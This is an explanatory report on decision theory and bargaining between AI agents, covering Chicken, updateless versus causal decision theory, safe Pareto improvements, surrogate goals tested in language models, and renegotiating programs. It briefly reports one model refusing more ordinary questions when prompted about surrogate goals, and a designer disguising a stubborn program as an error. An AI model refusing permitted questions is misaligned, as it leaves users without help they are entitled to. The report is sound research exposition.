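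Alice can't work this out from his program. Two cars might both run the single instruction "go straight", one because of a programming error and the other because its designer expected people to swerve. Agents that read each other's source code would see no difference between them. Alice has to know where the program came from and what its designer expected, and a designer who expected people to swerve has a strong incentive to make the program look like an error.

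Stubbornness can also be strategic without anyone intending it. Suppose a mutation makes an animal stubborn, and its descendants multiply because other animals give way. The first mutant is naturally stubborn, but by the same test its distant descendants are strategically stubborn, because the trait would have died out if other animals had stood firm.

If Alice catches just 3% of strategic drivers and crashes into them, stubbornness isn't worthwhile, for the same reason as when she refuses to swerve 3% of the time at random. But she loses 99 each time she mistakes a natural driver for a strategic one, so she should give way unless she has strong evidence about the driver's history. Unlike when she refuses at random, she then crashes mostly into drivers who tried to exploit her.

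### CDT agents among cooperators

The population puzzle is harder for defenders of updateless theories to dismiss, because this time the winner follows a decision theory. Dai calls the puzzle 2TDT-1CDT, where TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's. Most agents in a population are updateless, but a few are CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

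Suppose a tenth of the population are CDT agents, who always defect, and the rest are updateless agents, who all reason alike. Each updateless agent averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agents then average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. If these are their only two policies, the updateless agents keep cooperating until CDT agents make up two thirds of the population.

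No one is deceived here, because everyone knows the proportions. A CDT agent that converted would drop from 4.6 to about 2.7, so it has no reason to convert. An updateless agent doesn't want to convert either. Dai argues that it would expect the others to make the same change, which would leave them all with 1. In this population, then, each theory recommends that its followers keep it, which gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

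In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete directly with other theories and argues that its potential to outperform them is robust. In Dai's population, however, evolution would favour CDT. If agents with higher payoffs have more offspring, the CDT share grows until it reaches two thirds, when the updateless agents start defecting too and everyone gets 1. To avoid losing share, updateless agents would need some way to recognise each other. One commenter suggested that they might all defect to discourage the existence of CDT agents. This could deter a designer from building CDT agents, but random mutations don't respond to incentives.

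Training can put similar pressure on a language model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's better-scoring responses more likely, in games where the model plays against copies of itself. The training compares each response's score with the average for a group of the model's responses. If nine responses in a group of ten cooperate and one defects, and each is scored against the whole group with the payoffs used here, the cooperators get 2.7, the defector gets 4.6, and the average is 2.89. Training therefore reinforces defection, along with the CDT reasoning that led to it, even though the average would be 3 if every response cooperated.

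The usual reply to Dai is that anyone benefits from being mistaken for a cooperator. One reader compared the CDT agent to someone who knows he can get away with cheating while everyone else thinks they can't. Another attributed the advantage to being in a smaller group. Dai objected that a lone updateless agent among CDT agents does no better than they do, so the theory must matter. The second reader then proposed two groups that each coordinate internally but not with each other.

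If the groups are nine tenths and one tenth of the population, the larger does best to cooperate and the smaller to defect, even if every agent is updateless. They average 2.7 and 4.6, as before. The minority benefits because its choices aren't tied to the majority's. Following CDT is only one way to achieve that, and a haggling agent that concedes slowly enough could do the same. This is a good answer to the claim that CDT is the better theory, but it doesn't give the CDT agents a reason to switch.

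The same reader hoped that a correct theory would make the groups cooperate. An agent that has just woken up with its utility function in a sealed envelope could, before opening it, commit to cooperating with everyone else who ever wakes up in that position. The reader expected this to raise total utility. But the CDT agents would open their envelopes without committing first.

### When FDT would rather be something else

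*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* claims that FDT sometimes fails the self-endorsement test even among copies. In its example, someone clones an agent, randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. The copies then play a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs listed inmate first.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
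| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Under the published equation for FDT, the guard sets the output of its decision function for the input "you are the guard". The inmate's choice is the output for a different input, and neither output depends on the other. The guard therefore holds the inmate's choice fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. Even if both outputs come from a shared earlier computation, the *do* operator cuts the link between that computation and the output being set. An agent that knew in advance it would play this game would want to follow a different rule.

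The fault disappears if the agent chooses a policy before learning its role, as it did for UDT 1.0. Cooperating in both roles averages 3.5, defecting in both averages −0.5, and cooperating in only one averages 0.5. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version, and the essay's author agreed that it seems to solve the problem.

The repair works because the guard and the inmate run the same program and either role was possible beforehand. It also depends on how likely each role was. If the original agent cares only about its own payoff and thinks it is more than 80% likely to become the guard, its best policy is to defect as the guard and cooperate as the inmate, at its clone's expense.

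### Which tests can a theory still pass?

No theory can pass a performance test that requires doing best against every opponent. A theory could still pass a weaker test, such as getting an efficient result with copies of itself and never getting less than the maximin payoff. In Chicken, a driver who tosses the shared coin with copies and swerves for everyone else meets that standard, though he gets only −1 against every bully. Anyone who sets a stricter test has to decide which opponents matter.

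This makes it hard to keep the ban on arbitrary priors. Whether standing firm or giving way is better depends on the mixture of drivers, so a rule that chooses between them has to weight the possible drivers, and those weights act as a prior. This supports Kosoy's view that a subjective prior is unavoidable. There may still be a reason to prefer one prior over others, but it can't be that agents with that prior do best against every opponent.

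A theory can still give a definite verdict in every game if it has a prior and a way to break ties. Self-endorsement also remains possible, at least for agents that choose policies, but CDT agents can pass that test too if they have enough cooperative neighbours. Limits on computation hardly affect this result, because the rock would still get 5 against an agent with unlimited computing power if that agent swerved.

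## Agreements that limit the cost of failed bargaining

Agents that can't agree on a split may still agree to make failure less harmful. Suppose Alice and Bob both claim a territory worth 100. She demands 70 and he demands 50, which is more than 100 in total, so they go to war. Alice has a 60% chance of winning the territory, and each side loses 80 in the fighting. On average she ends up with 60 − 80 = −20, and he ends up with 40 − 80 = −40.

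Alice and her opponent could agree beforehand to make the demands they would have made anyway but, if those demands clash, to simulate the war and abide by the result. A lottery that gives Alice the territory 60% of the time could replace the simulation. If the territory is worth 100, she then averages 60 and he averages 40. Neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair split or estimate how likely a clash is. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

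This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. If p stands for those strategies and U(p) for the resulting payoffs, a transformation f is a safe Pareto improvement when

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every player and every p,

and some player does strictly better for some p. An agreement to split the territory 60–40 fails this test, because Alice would lose by it if Bob had been going to accept her demand for 70.

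The simulated war passes the test only if it doesn't change how the two sides bargain. Bob would accept 30 to avoid a real war, in which he averages −40, but he would refuse 30 if refusing led instead to a lottery that gives him 40. Alice could then no longer get 70 by threatening war, so she has a reason to reject the agreement unless Bob bargains as if the war were real.

### Keeping the incentives of a real conflict

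Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) avoids this by having representatives bargain. Two countries each appoint a commission to decide whether to demand an oil-rich desert. If both send armies to demand it, they fight and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each. The countries can instead tell their commissions to make demands without sending armies, while still rewarding them as if clashing demands led to −3 each. The commissions then face the same incentives, but the countries get 1 each when the demands clash. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since an armed country could invade an unarmed one.

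To show that this is safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer need to assume that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does. They also need to assume that the commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to people who choose the rules of a game for others and can't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

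The countries also have to verify what each other's commissions want, which is difficult when people make the decisions in their heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for commitments that an observer can check by watching what the players do. In a token game, the players first commit to act in the real game according to what they both write down, and then write moves on paper.

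Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply this to a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, giving the first driver 8 and himself 0. He would never concede, because swerving is always better for him. But the total of 8 is the highest in the game, so drivers who can pay each other can use that outcome to fund an improvement.

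| What the drivers write | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the drivers' preferences, even between gambles, so they should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. No outcome is worse for either driver than before.

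Payments alone can't improve the version of Chicken used in the rest of this report. When one driver goes straight and the other swerves, their payoffs already add up to 4, the highest possible total. Neither driver can gain there unless the other loses, so each driver's payoffs of 5 and −1 must stay the same. A straight-line rescaling that keeps two different payoffs the same can't change any others, including the −100.

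Sauerberg and Oesterheld get a better result by adding an outside buyer. Whatever the drivers write, one actually goes straight and the other swerves. They then pay each other and the buyer until each has the payoff that their written moves would have produced. If both write "straight", each still ends up with −100, but they have paid the buyer 204 in total instead of crashing. A buyer who expects the equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability 5/104 should pay about 4.1 for this contract. If the drivers share that price, each averages 2, the same as with the shared coin. The scheme assumes that the drivers can pay a debt as bad as a crash, which is a strong assumption when the conflict is a war.

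### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, a researcher on risks of extreme suffering, proposed in 2017 that an agent could protect its principal by also caring about something the principal doesn't care about. In the earlier blackmail example, if the blackmailer publishes the letters, the victim loses 50 and he loses 5. Suppose she hands her decisions to an AI agent and gives it the surrogate goal of preventing him from burning 5 of his own money, which it minds exactly as much as publication. The blackmailer can now threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she loses nothing.

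The blackmailer doesn't lose by threatening to burn money instead of publishing the letters. If the agent pays a third of the time, the blackmailer breaks even with either threat. The agent loses 36.7 on average if the threat is to publish the letters, but only 3.3 if it is to burn money. Even an agent that never pays can benefit from the switch, because a blackmailer who misjudges it may burn money instead of publishing the letters.

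For this to work, the agent has to give in equally often to the two threats when carrying them out would be equally bad for the threatener, and the threatener has to believe that it will. If the agent gave in less often to the threat to burn money, he would go back to threatening the victim with the letters. The victim is tempted to make this mistake and have her agent always refuse, because once she expects only threats to burn money, refusing does her no harm. An agent that already has the surrogate goal, and so minds the burning, should therefore decide how often to pay.

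If both threats cost the blackmailer the same to carry out, he is indifferent between them. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for him. For example, the agent might treat a threat to burn 4.5 like a threat of publication that would cost the blackmailer 5. This compensates him for the risk that the surrogate goal is a bluff, but it also makes threats slightly more profitable. To keep them unprofitable, the agent would have to pay less than 31% of the time instead of 33%.

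### Giving surrogate goals to language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spend money spreading rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

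The researchers compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. About two thirds of the scenarios were used for training and the rest for testing. The third, a three-step method, used separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. The model that responds never receives the surrogate threat, so it can't reason that burning money is harmless.

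For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. A model that took the goal too literally might, for instance, campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes.

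| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | much the worst | just over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | best | 9% |
| Three steps | close second | 1–5% |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard capability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4 was unaffected. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced usable results for that model in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

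These models are far behind current ones, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024, so the ranking may not hold today. The experiments show that a model can react to two threats in much the same way, but they don't test whether a blackmailer would believe this and change his threat. The models could only give in or refuse. If the restaurant owner could answer the rumours with advertisements, it is unclear what response to burning money would match that.

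### Programs that renegotiate

Surrogate goals change what an agent wants. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, leave goals alone and use programs that can read each other's source code. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which does the bargaining, and works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, run the default.
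2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, propose an outcome that is better for at least one player and worse for neither.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, carry it out. If not, do what the defaults would have done.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs both go straight by default. If both programs also propose replacing the crash with the shared coin, each driver averages 2 instead of losing 100.

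Alice can add renegotiation to her default program without knowing much about Bob. If their proposals match, she does at least as well as in the default outcome. If they don't, she gets what she would have got without renegotiation, as long as Bob's program doesn't treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player is certain the other's program won't do this. They don't assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, so the argument covers drivers who crash because each wrongly expected the other to swerve.

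But the proposals may not match. Alice might propose the coin while Bob proposes that she swerve. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how players can make sure the sets overlap. Their method uses the worst payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome, which is −1 in Chicken because the efficient outcomes run from (5, −1) to (−1, 5). To replace a crash, Alice adds to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly −1 and herself at least −1, and Bob does the reverse, so both sets contain (−1, −1).

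The drivers can reach this outcome by crashing 1% of the time and otherwise swerving together, which is much better than crashing every time. In general, each player gets at least as much as if it had given in to the other's most extreme efficient demand.

Alice can safely offer this much because it gives Bob no more than he would get by swerving for her. If she also offered the coin, he could get 2, so he might withdraw his consent to outcomes in which she gets 5 and he gets −1. The proof therefore also assumes she is certain that Bob won't withdraw any of his own offers in response to her extra ones.

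Under these assumptions, no higher guarantee is possible, even with many rounds of renegotiation. If each driver expects the other to concede almost everything in the end, both may offer only tiny improvements each round and finish barely above −1. Lukas Finnveden also pointed out that the published construction makes the fallback offer unconditionally, so Bob risks little by bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

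In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton also require each agent either to think that its choice of commitment is negligible evidence about the other's or to ignore such evidence. A CDT agent meets this condition automatically. An updateless agent that thinks Bob reasons much as it does may not meet it, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover that agent.

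### A safety net can encourage larger demands

A guarantee of −1 instead of −100 could make the commitment race worse. In the earlier version, two drivers who both waited got 2 each from the coin, and Alice did better to commit only if she thought there was less than a 3% chance that Bob would commit too. Suppose both now expect renegotiation to turn a crash into −1 each. If Bob commits with probability p, Alice does better to commit when

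5(1 − p) − p > 2(1 − p) − p,

which is true for every p below 1. Both therefore commit and get −1, although fear of a crash might have led them to wait and get 2. Renegotiation still improves on whatever defaults they choose, but it has changed which defaults they choose.

In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. In this example, Alice satisfies participation independence because she has committed before she learns whether Bob's program renegotiates. She violates foreknowledge independence because she would have been more careful if she had known that a crash would be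 real.

The Center is unsure whether agents need to insist on foreknowledge independence. The Chicken example suggests that they often should, because otherwise the safety net may leave both sides worse off than they would be without one. But the condition is hard to verify, because Bob can read Alice's final program without learning what she would have written if she had believed something different about him.

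The agenda also includes the question of whether the results hold when one agent commits first and broadcasts its commitment. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds, though the incentives may change. Another question is whether agents will respond to each other's exact programs or to crude facts such as "this agent uses safe Pareto improvements". If they respond to crude facts, a party that stays out of the agreement might bargain harder against everyone who has joined, and joining would make an agent easier to exploit.

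Some of the Center's concerns are about timing. As a precaution, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and reports that the models it has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

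### Conflict over what only one side knows

Agents with compatible ideas of fairness can still fight if one of them has private information. Suppose Alice and Bob dispute the territory again, but a war now costs each side only 20. Bob wins 80% of the time if he is strong and 20% if he is weak, and Alice thinks there is a 1/4 chance that he is strong. A strong Bob averages 60 from fighting, so Alice would have to offer him 60 to be sure of peace, which would leave her with 40. If she offers him slightly more than nothing, a weak Bob accepts and a strong one fights. She then averages almost 75, so she makes the low offer and risks war.

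If Bob is strong, he wants to prove it, because Alice would rather offer him 60 and keep 40 than fight him and average 0. But the proof might consist of military plans that would help her win. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure addresses this problem by having Bob's program reveal the plans only if Alice's program has committed to make a peaceful deal based on what it learns and not to use the plans against him.

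This removes the need to fight to prove strength, but Alice and a strong Bob still have to divide the 40 they save by not fighting. Renegotiation could limit the damage if they fail to agree. The published results on renegotiation assume that both sides know all the payoffs, though DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that conditional disclosure could extend them to private information.

### Disagreeing about the improvement

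Several safe Pareto improvements are usually available, and the parties may prefer different ones. In the first territorial dispute, Alice might accept only a lottery that matches her 60% chance of winning the war, while Bob accepts only an even one. Both would do far better with either lottery than with war, yet they could still go to war over which one to use. Renegotiation would limit the loss here too. Each side's worst efficient outcome is to get none of the territory, so each would be sure of at least 0, instead of the −20 and −40 from war.

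Some kinds of improvement are easier to agree on than others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for improvements in 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting players pay each other made token games useful in many more cases. It also tended to make the choice between improvements harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. Changing the representatives' goals tended to produce easier bargaining problems, but those changes are harder to verify.

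An improvement that everyone could agree on may still not be anyone's best option. Oesterheld has pointed out that showing an improvement is better than an agent's default strategy doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy. For example, a blackmail victim who would otherwise pay a third of the time does better with a surrogate goal, but she would do better still if blackmailers believed that she would never pay and left her alone.
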